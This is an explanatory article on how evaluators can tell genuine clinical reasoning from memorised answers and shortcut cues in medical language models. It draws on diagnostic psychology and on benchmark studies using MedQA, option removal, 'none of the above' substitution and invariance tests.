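# How to tell clinical reasoning from shortcut matching in medical language models

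## What counts as clinical reasoning and what counts as a shortcut

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mainly by having it predict the next word or word fragment. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) says this stage gives the model both a general command of language and a broad knowledge of the world. Further training on example answers, or with rewards for good ones, shapes how the model responds. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. "Medical language model" is a loose label. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) applies it to any language model that does a central job in medical or clinical work, including general-purpose chatbots not designed for medicine.

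A medical language model can name the right disease by reasoning from the patient's findings, but it may also do so because the question was in its training text or because some quirk of the wording gave the answer away. The diagnosis looks the same in each case. Sim and Chen distinguish the reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion, from the reasoning behaviour, which is the flow of logic that leads to it. They complain that most evaluations measure only the outcome.

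Models are usually tested on vignettes, short written patient cases that each end with a question. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected questions publicly available online from real and mock medical licensing exams. They released them as MedQA, which became a standard benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models). The English part has 12,723 questions. Jin and colleagues shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The best system they tried in 2020 scored 36.7%. By April 2026, Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, listed thirteen models above 95%, with OpenAI's o1 first at 96.5%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the top scores can hardly go any higher.

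The running example is a MedQA vignette. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but he had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine contains white blood cells and leukocyte esterase, an enzyme those cells release, but a urine culture grows nothing. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia, and nearly any current model should get it right.

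### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

Doctors and AI researchers use the word "mechanistic" differently. Mechanistic clinical reasoning means reaching a diagnosis by working out which disease process would cause the patient's findings. For the man in the vignette, a doctor might reason that bacteria in the urethra provoke inflammation, which brings in white cells, and that these cells account for the enzyme. The culture stays empty because chlamydia multiplies only inside living cells, not on an ordinary culture plate.

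In AI research, "mechanism" refers to the workings of the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of "mechanistic" in the study of language models, two of which describe research communities more than methods. The narrowest technical use requires a causal account of how the model's internal states turn an input into an output. Testing only inputs and outputs does not qualify, nor does finding internal activity that merely correlates with an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this kind of causal analysis on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

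One meaning can easily apply without the other. A researcher could trace a model's internal mechanism in full and find that it only retrieves a memorised exam answer. The fact that a model works by predicting the next word also doesn't show that it cannot be reasoning about disease. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls that sort of argument a fallacy of re-description, and holds that restating what a model does as word prediction or matrix multiplication cannot settle which causal mechanisms are at work in it.

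### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

There is no agreed definition of clinical reasoning against which to judge models. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, treat the lack of agreement among medical educators as a settled finding and adopt a working definition for their paper. The better guide is probably what doctors do, which researchers have studied in experiments for some fifty years.

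*How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reviews studies from the 1970s in which physicians and students thought aloud while interviewing standardised patients (people playing a scripted patient). Physicians form one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter, then look for information that would confirm or refute them. Ren and colleagues split this cycle into abduction (proposing diseases that could explain the first findings), deduction (predicting what else each disease should produce) and induction (settling on the diagnosis best supported by the accumulated evidence). In the vignette, painful urination might suggest a urethral infection, a bladder infection or a stone. A stone would often leave blood in the urine, but this man's urine has none.

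However, medical students also tested hypotheses, so the procedure did not explain expertise. Experts had better hypotheses, and skill on one case did not predict skill on another, even within a specialty. This makes it hard to grade a model by its written steps, since a novice can also produce an orderly list of possible diagnoses and check each against the findings.

Researchers then turned to what doctors know and how they store it. Schmidt and Mamede favour an account in which students in their early years build causal networks that trace the physiology from a disease's origin to its symptoms. These students work through a case slowly, explaining one symptom at a time. With practice, they condense each chain of causes into a single concept, a change the researchers call encapsulation. Given a patient with an infected heart valve and sepsis, students reasoned step by step from contaminated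 syringes to the symptoms, while experts used the word "sepsis" in place of those steps.

As doctors see more patients, they organize their knowledge into illness scripts, which are stored pictures of a disease. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, describe a script as containing the conditions that make the disease likely, the fault in the body, and the signs and symptoms that result. In their example, a young woman holds the left side of her head and says the pain started slowly. Her doctor immediately recalls his migraine script and expects throbbing pain and sensitivity to light. If he finds both, he may not ask whether sleep relieves the headache. But if she also has a fever, he recalls a script for brain abscess too, and has to slow down and choose between them.

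Causal knowledge persists through this process. Schmidt and Mamede describe experiments in which students learned the features of a disease with or without an explanation of how the disease produces them. Those given the explanations diagnosed more accurately after a delay, seemingly because knowing the mechanism helped them remember the features together. Causal reasoning and recognition are therefore hard to separate in people, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be easier to separate in models.

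### Experts match patterns, and can match the wrong thing

Pattern recognition, which means matching a case to a known clinical picture, is a normal part of diagnosis and not just something doctors do when they are tired or careless. *Non‐analytical models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Young and Brooks, 2007) reviewed studies in dermatology, electrocardiography and psychiatry and found that clinicians at every level, from novice to subspecialist, use it. Schmidt and Mamede note that radiologists can detect abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after a fifth of a second, which leaves no time to reason about physiology. Often the match is to a particular earlier patient. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* (1997) estimates that about 30% of dermatological diagnosis depends on resemblance to a specific previous example.

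A doctor who diagnoses by resemblance to earlier cases can be misled by an irrelevant similarity. Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, showed this with 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents (qualified doctors in specialty training). Participants first studied heart tracings, each with a short clinical scenario. They then read new tracings with a different correct diagnosis, some of which came with scenarios similar to the earlier ones. The residents read 46% of the tracings correctly without a familiar scenario and 23% with one. The students did equally well under both conditions. The study was small, but the misleading scenarios hurt only the group with more training. Schmidt and Mamede give the patient's occupation as an example of an irrelevant feature that can have this effect.

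Young, Brooks and Norman (2011), in *The influence of familiar non‐diagnostic information on the diagnostic decisions of novices*, isolated the effect more tightly, though with 36 psychology undergraduates rather than clinicians. They taught the students four simplified psychiatric diagnoses, then tested them on cases whose symptoms supported two diagnoses equally. Each case also included a detail, such as a name or age, that cued one of the two diagnoses by resembling a patient from training. On average, the students gave the cued diagnosis a probability of 52.6% and the alternative 38.9%. They also reported more symptoms in support of the cued diagnosis. Anyone reading their answers would have seen clinical findings and a conclusion, but no mention of the familiar detail.

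In one of the radiology studies in *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, trained observers saw about 50% more abnormal features when the film bag carried a suggestive patient history, on normal films as well as abnormal ones. So a person's stated reasons are weak evidence of what drove the diagnosis. The same doubt applies to a model's written explanation. Researchers use the term faithfulness for whether an explanation reflects what drove the answer, and Jiang and colleagues accordingly distinguish the reasoning a response expresses from the process that produced the response.

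Pattern matching is not a fault in itself. Researchers disagree about what causes diagnostic error. Some trace most of it to biases in fast, intuitive thinking and want doctors trained to catch them. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argue that errors also arise in slow, deliberate thinking, and that their source is missing knowledge. Teaching experiments tend to support the second view. Schmidt and Mamede report that courses on how to reason have had little or no effect on diagnostic accuracy, while teaching doctors which features distinguish similar-looking diseases did protect them against bias. If that view is right, a model that matches patterns should be judged by which features it matches on.

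### What makes a cue a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a test set but has no clinical bearing on it, so a model that relies on the cue fails when it stops predicting the answer. Until then, the model scores the same as one that uses sound knowledge. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes moved to other corners it could only guess, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Testing it on any number of pictures with the original arrangement would not have revealed this.

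The standard medical example of a shortcut comes from imaging and predates today's language models. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on films from a third hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai films, at 34.2% against 1.2% for the NIH. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking the films only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new films from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana.

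Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions of the film also contained enough information to identify the hospital.

The more persuasive part of the study is an experiment that varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on films from the two hospitals but only 0.641 on films from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set contained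 just 39 films with pneumonia, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The network trained on both hospitals still scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, where knowing the hospital cannot help rank one patient above another. Some of that performance might come from finer shortcuts, but probably not all of it. For example, a network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency films from its ward films, and the rates of pneumonia differed between them. Retellings therefore tend to overstate the case, as when Geirhos and colleagues write that the classifier managed without learning much about pneumonia at all. A model can use a shortcut and real findings together, and a single accuracy figure does not separate their contributions.

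One fair objection to calling the hospital a shortcut is that a doctor who works where a third of the films show pneumonia ought to expect more pneumonia. The base rate is likewise useful to a model used only at those two hospitals. But it isn't evidence from the film, and it stops being useful when the model is used elsewhere.

Moving a model to a new hospital doesn't always break the link between a shortcut and the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that detects tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. To find this kind of shortcut, an evaluator has to know enough medicine to recognize when the link would fail.

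### Four explanations of a right answer

When a model answers "chlamydia" to the vignette above, there are at least four rival accounts of how it got there.

A model may answer a question correctly because the question was in its training data. MedQA has been public since 2020, and Vals AI notes that developers could have included it in training data. People also rely on memorization, and Geirhos and colleagues cite educational research in which rote learning improved marks on typical multiple-choice exams.

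The answer may also have come from a cue in the options. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists question-writing flaws that let an examinee answer without knowing the material, such as a correct option that differs in length from the others or a wrong one that doesn't fit the question grammatically. Shuffling the options, as Jin and colleagues did, removes position cues but not wording cues. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites earlier findings that models sometimes choose correctly when key parts of the question are missing. They could have used a cue in the options or remembered the question. An irrelevant detail in the case can also act as a cue, as the scenarios did for Hatala's residents.

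The model may instead have drawn on a sound clinical association. A young man with recent unprotected sex, pain on urinating, white cells and an empty culture is a familiar picture of chlamydia, and recognising it is good medicine. The last possibility is causal inference, in which the model infers chlamydia because an organism that lives inside cells would produce white cells but no growth in the culture.

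Different tests bear on different pairs of explanations.

| Explanations to separate | Test | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered question or cue in the options | Remove the options | A remembered answer can survive; an answer that depended on the options should not |
| Cue in the options or clinical knowledge (association or causal inference) | Show the options without the case | Only the cue still gives the right answer |
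| Irrelevant detail in the case or clinical knowledge | Invariance test: change the detail and nothing else | The answer moves if the detail was driving it |
| Remembered question or clinical knowledge | Counterfactual variant: change one decisive finding | Memory returns the old answer; knowledge leads to a new one |
| Clinical association or causal inference | A case that looks like one disease while its physiology points to another | Uncertain; behaviour may not settle it |

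These tests are harder to interpret than a table suggests. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models, removes the options and has a separate judge model decide whether each free-text answer matches the key. The model being tested must then recall an answer rather than recognise one, but the question also becomes harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Without the options, a careful doctor reading the vignette might include gonorrhoea among the possible diagnoses, and a strict judge could mark that wrong. A drop in score after removing the options therefore doesn't prove that the model had been exploiting them.

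Association and causal inference are the hardest to tell apart from a model's behaviour. Suppose an evaluator changes the culture result so that it shows *E. coli*, and the model changes its diagnosis to an ordinary urinary infection. Someone reasoning from physiology would do the same, but so would someone who only knew which diagnosis goes with each set of findings, because the altered case is as familiar as the original. Unusual cases help somewhat, but a model with enough stored associations may still match a causal reasoner on every case the evaluator thinks to write. A model that does reason causally may also fail a hard case because it lacks a fact.

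Remembering a question can also be hard to distinguish from recognizing a clinical association. Schmidt and Mamede describe illness scripts that range from general prototypes to memories of individual patients, so remembering particular cases is a normal part of human expertise. If a model's training text contained dozens of vignettes similar to a test question, a correct answer to a reworded version would be about equally consistent with memory and recognition. Changing a decisive finding would help distinguish the two, provided the altered case is not also in the training text, which outsiders cannot check for most commercial models.

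When a model's behaviour can't show how it reached an answer, the remaining evidence has to come from inside the model. Tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders read its internal activity, and experiments can alter that activity to see whether the answer changes. Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on the patient. It makes little difference whether the model recognised a pattern or worked out the cause for a man with textbook chlamydia, but it matters more for someone whose findings fit a familiar pattern for an unfamiliar reason.

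## Ruling out remembered questions and clues in the answer options

An evaluator should first rule out remembered questions and clues in the answer options, because these are easier to check than clinical reasoning. The evaluator starts by looking for signs that the model has seen the questions, then tests it with the options removed, with the options shuffled, and with the correct option replaced by "None of the other answers". Finally, the evaluator tries unpublished questions.

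### Checking whether the model has seen the questions

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its questions were in a model's training text. Outsiders usually can't search that text, so they look for indirect signs. Some tests use the probability that the model assigns to a passage. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to the published order of a benchmark's questions than to a shuffled order unless it was trained on the published file. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so evaluators can only prompt the model for details it shouldn't be able to supply without having been trained on the benchmark. *From Small to Large* cites an experiment with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, in which researchers hid one wrong option from each question. GPT-4 filled in the exact missing option 57% of the time.

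*From Small to Large* also reports two checks of this kind, run on twelve models in September 2026. In one, the researchers gave each model only the four answer options and asked it to write the original question. A separate judge model decided whether the two questions asked the same thing. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, while the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructed 9.3%. On average, the models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest.

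Answer options often reveal a question's topic, so a model can reconstruct the question without having memorised it. Someone who saw only the options chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the syphilis bacterium might guess that the patient has a genital or urinary complaint. Two runs of a Claude model, acting as raters, read 120 of the successful reconstructions and judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found a reconstruction that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. The accuracy gap also vanished when the researchers compared different models on the same question, so it probably arose because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

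In a second, more direct check, each model had to complete 180 longer questions after seeing the first half of each. One version of the prompt named the dataset, which should help a model that has memorised it, and the other mentioned only a medical exam. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the original, the endings scored 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without. The models reproduced the original ending nearly word for word in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without.

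A clean result like this makes word-for-word recall unlikely but rules out little else. A model could fail to reproduce the vignette's wording and still have learned, perhaps from a website that discusses the question, that the man with white cells and an empty culture has chlamydia. A bad result isn't conclusive either, since a model that can recite a question may also have learned enough medicine to answer it. These checks are best used to screen out the questions the model can recite before scoring the rest.

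### Taking the options away

*From Small to Large* gave the same twelve models 2,576 questions with and without answer options. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA (an Indian entrance-exam set) and MedBullets (written for US board preparation). When the options were removed, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 23 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best without options, fell from 89.8% to 65.9%, and MedGemma 4B, a small Google model specialised in medicine, fell from 78.8% to 38.8%. The paper's most direct reading is that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures skill at using the choices rather than medical knowledge.

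This is probably too strong, because blind guessing explains some of the gap. A model that knew the answers to 50.9% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 63%, which accounts for 12 of the 31 points.

Some of the questions also make no sense without their options. One MedMCQA item asks for "the true statement" about a baby molar, and nobody could reliably give the expected answer without seeing the options. The paper describes no step that removed such questions, and the average drop was largest on MedMCQA, at about 36 points compared with 29 on MedQA. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) did remove questions that referred to the options or were not complete sentences. Only 63% of one collection remained, even though its creators had already tried to limit it to questions that work without options.

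The answer options also indicate what kind of answer the examiner wants and how specific it should be. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts for *From Small to Large* agreed with 49 and called one borderline. In the borderline case, the model had answered "DNA damage" where the key specified breaks in both strands. The review is good evidence that the judge applied the answer key accurately, but weaker evidence that the answers it rejected were medically wrong.

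Finally, some models seem to have reasoned less when there were no options to work through. The three models with the largest drops used about nine to eleven times fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per question without the options, while the others had a less than fivefold reduction. These ratios come from dividing the study's token totals by the number of questions. They are approximate because the totals include the prompts and the multiple-choice total covers an extra benchmark. Two of the three models with the largest drops are the medically specialised ones. The paper suggests that medical training makes models lean more on the choices, but a shorter chain of thought could explain the same result.

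A smaller study, *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026), found almost no dependence on answer options. It used 162 vignettes with up to ten options each. The open version removed the options and asked for a diagnosis and a list of alternatives. Clinicians graded the answers and accepted clear synonyms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% with options and 88.9% without, and DeepSeek R1 scored 86.4% and 80.9%. The researchers ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine, so the models may have been able to look things up. Even so, it seems that a strong model may lose only a few points without options when the vignette ends in a diagnosis and a clinician grades the answer. The 31-point figure reflects the questions and the grading as well as the models.

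One way around the grading problem is to have the model work out an answer to the bare question, then show it the options and make it pick one immediately. Raman and colleagues tested this and other arrangements with 27 models on 15 mostly non-medical benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores obtained this way were a good guide to free-text performance. When large models could reason with the options in view, they scored well above their free-text level. Part of that gap may not come from shortcuts, since a model may pick the option closest to the answer it had already reached. This explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering) was right with the options and wrong without them.

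The arrangement is limited in practice because most reasoning models can't answer without reasoning again, which gives them a second chance to exploit the options. Raman and colleagues avoided this by using Qwen3 models, which let the user switch reasoning off.

They also measured the clues in the options directly by showing models the options without the question. Qwen3 32B beat random guessing by 13 points. An above-chance score on this test is hard to attribute to clinical skill, but it could come from memory of the question as well as the wording of the options. Evaluators run a similar test on models that read images by removing the picture.

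### Shuffling the options

Models tend to pick some option letters more often than others, so their answers can change when the options are reordered. To test for this, an evaluator asks each question several times with the correct answer in different positions, and credits the model only if it picks the same content every time. Many models also give different answers when an identical prompt is rerun. The share of answers that change this way is the noise floor, and only changes beyond it are evidence that the order of the options affects the model's answers.

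MedQA's answer options need to be reshuffled even though Jin and colleagues already shuffled them once, because that order has been public for six years. A model could have learned which letter is correct for the urethritis question.

Shuffling the options is the easiest of these checks to interpret, because their order has no clinical meaning and changing it doesn't make the question harder, provided no option refers to another by its letter. A model whose answers change well beyond the noise floor is relying on position or on a remembered letter. A pass is less informative, because shuffling doesn't remove clues in the wording or prevent a model from recalling the answer's text.

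### Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, and the test used 68 of the questions. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave both versions of each to six models and prompted them to reason step by step. The models were DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

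All six models did worse on the altered questions. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.8 points, or six questions, and o3-mini lost 16.2. Llama-3.3-70B lost 38.2 points and ended at 42.6%. The other three lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points, but which model had which drop differs between the paper's text and its table.

Even people who know the answer do worse when "none of the above" is correct, which weakens Bedi and colleagues' argument that a drop in a model's score suggests pattern matching. They argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that truly reasons should score the same on both. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (Little, 2023) reviews an experiment in which people did better on trivia questions when they recalled the answer unaided than when they were given options and "none of the above" was correct. Some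 of them must have known the answer and still chosen a wrong option. In two psychology classes, Little tested only one question of this kind with tempting wrong options, and 22% of one class and 7% of the other got it right.

In other studies, students' scores were lower by about 20 points or more when "none" was correct. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite earlier research in which average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. Klapproth (2025), in *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, gave 128 university students a 30-question test of political knowledge. The group with ordinary options averaged 75%, and the group for whom "none" was correct on 20 of the questions averaged 49%. A third group, for whom "none" was usually a wrong option, averaged 44%, so the presence of "none" may have been enough to lower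 scores. In Little's experiments, however, students' scores did not fall when "none" replaced a wrong option.

| Who answered | Questions | Ordinary options | "None" correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MedQA | 92.6% | 83.8% | Bedi and colleagues |
| o3-mini | MedQA | 95.6% | 79.4% | Bedi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MedQA | 80.9% | 42.6% | Bedi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MMLU | 90.8% | 65.7% | Tam and colleagues |
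| Students | Earlier research | 61.4% | 41.8% | Tam and colleagues |
| Students | Political knowledge | 75% | 49% (on 20 of 30 questions) | Klapproth |

These students were not doctors answering medical questions, so their scores can't serve as a baseline for the 68 questions, and Bedi and colleagues did not test any people. But by the paper's argument, the students were also pattern matching, and more so than DeepSeek-R1. A panel of physicians answering both versions of the 68 questions would greatly clarify what the drop means.

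The altered question is understandably harder. Klapproth explains that removing the correct answer turns recognition into recall. Medicine adds to the difficulty because many exam questions ask for the best option, not the only true one. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns that when "none" is the correct answer to a question of judgement, the examinee has to weigh each option against everything the examiner might have listed. In the example that Bedi and colleagues print, the answer they removed was "Reassurance". To choose "none", a model has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, whereas before it only had to decide that reassurance was better.

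Models may also have learned to pick the best available option, even when none is correct. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) made the same substitution in questions from MedMCQA and MMLU, and most of the models it tested failed to choose "none", except ChatGPT-4o and its smaller version. If chlamydia were removed from the options for the man with urethritis, a model with this habit might choose the syphilis bacterium because it is at least sexually transmitted. That would be a different fault from not knowing what the patient has, but still a real one, because a doctor who asks a model whether a patient has lupus or syphilis needs to know if it is neither.

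Training on questions with a "none" option helps, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the format is part of the problem. After Tam and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on such questions, its score when "none" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its score on ordinary questions barely changed, so it had probably not learned many new facts. But its score when "none" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so some of the gain came from choosing "none" more often.

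This trade-off reveals a flaw in the 2025 medical test. "None" was the right answer to all 68 altered questions, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. Even so, a general preference for "none" is probably not why DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did best. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models chose a "none" option 56% of the time when it was correct only 25% of the time, but that figure comes from prompts that showed the options without the question, and the models' written reasoning suggests they often suspected a trick. When the question was included, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none" in 58% of the cases where it was correct and only 6% of those where it was not. An evaluator can check for such a preference by including altered questions in which "none" is wrong.

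The six models in the medical test are now old. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ran a similar test on newer models, using mathematics questions. They deleted the correct option, told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and took off a point for choosing a wrong one. They also separately analysed the questions that each model had answered correctly in every ordinary run, so that missing knowledge could not explain a failure. On those questions, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Gemini 3.0 Flash 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a model can compute the answer and find that it is not among the options. On a mixed set of subjects, GPT-5-mini failed 42.2% of the time, against 12.8% in mathematics.

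The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When it mentioned the penalty but did not warn that every option might be invalid, the rate for Gemini 3.0 Flash was 31.2%. An evaluator measuring medical knowledge should include the warning, and report results without it separately as a test of whether the model detects a bad question on its own.

### Using new and fictional questions

A model can't have memorised that exact question if it is new, but someone has to write and check it. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to automate both jobs with MedEvalArena, a benchmark they can regenerate whenever the old questions leak. In late 2025, six leading models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote difficult questions in the style of specialty board exams. The same six models then judged every question. A question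 was kept if at least four models considered it logically sound and at least four rated it medically acceptable. This continued until each model had 50 valid questions, 300 in total.

The researchers searched MedQA and several other public sources for exact matches to the exam questions and shared runs of ten tokens, and found no duplicates or near-duplicates. The six models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the full exam. Five board-certified physicians answered a sample of 90 questions and got 85.6% right. At least half of the models answered correctly on 94.4% of the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to detect a gap of less than about 14 points.

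These scores are close to what leading models get on MedQA, so their MedQA results probably don't rest mainly on memorised items. But a search for shared wording can't detect a familiar case in new words, and Prem and colleagues acknowledge that their settings don't prevent a model from writing something it has memorised. The models were also tested on questions that they had helped select. If most of them shared a misconception, a question could pass with the wrong answer as its key, while a sound question that confused them would tend to be dropped. Both effects would raise scores. The panel filtered out many questions, accepting 94.8% of those from OpenAI's model but only 46.0% of those from DeepSeek's. Because every question came with five options, the exam also can't rule out that models used clues in the options.

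Having clinicians write new questions would avoid most of this, but would cost more. A cheaper option is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends, but the two sets have to be equally hard. All the models in *From Small to Large* scored 5 to 16 points lower on MedBullets, whose questions appeared from 2022 onwards, than on MedQA. The gap may be due to MedBullets being harder rather than to contamination of MedQA, because models reconstructed questions from their answer options about as often on both sets.

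Evaluators can also rule out remembered answers by inventing a disease or an organ and writing exam questions about it. Griot and colleagues tested models on fictional medical questions in 2025. No training text contains the answers, and knowledge of real medicine should help little, so a model should score at chance. If it does better, the extra marks come mostly from how the questions are written, though some may come from reasonable analogy, since a model could infer that an invented inflammatory disease responds to steroids. The test therefore measures how well a model can score on questions of that style using general test-taking skill. It can't show how much of a score on real questions comes from the same skill, because a model that has learned the answer doesn't need to guess.

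### Reading a pass or a fail

Suppose a model names chlamydia without seeing any options, picks it whatever order the options are in, chooses "none" when it is missing, and does equally well on newly written cases. The model is then very unlikely to depend on the options. Memory is harder to exclude. A model that had memorized this patient's diagnosis would pass the first three tests, including the "none" test, because chlamydia would not be among the options. Only the new cases are evidence against memory, and only if they are not old cases reworded. None of these tests changes the patient's details, so a model could also pass all of them while relying on an irrelevant detail in the vignette, such as the recent trip.

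Evaluators can learn more from a failure by comparing a model's answers to the same question across several formats than by comparing average scores. A model that writes "chlamydia" in free text but chooses syphilis over "none" when chlamydia isn't listed can produce the diagnosis but handles the format badly. A model that picks chlamydia from a list but writes "bladder infection" when given no options needed to see the right answer, either as a clue or as a legitimate reminder. Testing practising doctors with the same format changes would also help, because only the part of a model's drop in score that exceeds theirs is evidence of a weakness particular to the model.

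## Changing details that should not affect the diagnosis

The man with urethritis had unprotected sex on a recent trip. If he had met the same partner at home, the diagnosis would be the same, and a model that reasons from his findings should still answer chlamydia. In an invariance test, the evaluator edits a clinically irrelevant detail like this one, gives the model both versions of the case, and counts how often the answer changes. As with shuffled answer options, only changes beyond the noise floor count as evidence.

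### Choosing an edit and checking it

| Edit | Example in the urethritis case | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Pain on urinating" becomes "painful urination" | A synonym can be milder or more specific |
| Order of facts | The urine results come before the sexual history | The new order can imply a different course of illness |
| Lay wording | "It burns when I pee" | "Burning" is narrower than "pain" |
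| Emotional tone | He adds that he is terrified | Fear can itself be a symptom |
| Typing errors | "Urinatoin" | A wrong digit or drug name changes the facts |
| Irrelevant history | He broke his wrist as a child | An old illness may matter after all |
| Demographic label | The vignette gives his ethnicity | A label can shift the probability of a disease |

Some edits seem irrelevant to the diagnosis but change the evidence for it. Deleting this man's diabetes would remove a risk factor for an ordinary urinary infection, and adding a relative who plays down his symptoms would introduce a second account of how severe they are.

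Clinicians should compare each original case with its rewrite and confirm that the right answer is the same. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of triage advice, dropped every case in which clinicians judged that the rewrite had changed the recommendation. This removed 9.6% to 23.0% of cases for edits to gender and 9.4% to 26.5% for edits to tone, though some of that loss probably came from the clinicians' inconsistency. On the remaining cases, a Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether patients could manage at home fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the messages used more colourful language. Because clinicians had screened these cases, a change in clinical meaning is unlikely to explain the drop.

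The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a changed answer. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reorders, repeats and paraphrases evidence. It counts an answer as changed when the two diagnoses differ or when the model commits to a diagnosis in only one version.

### Measuring the noise floor

A model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature 0, identical prompts do not always produce identical answers, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit using 9,346 pairs of emergency vignettes, measured the noise floor, which is how often answers change when the same prompt is rerun. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an audit in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions on a rerun. One model's rate ranged from 2.2% (moving a patient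 to intensive care) to 17.9% (caution over controlled drugs). Evaluators therefore need to measure the floor separately for each model and clinical question.

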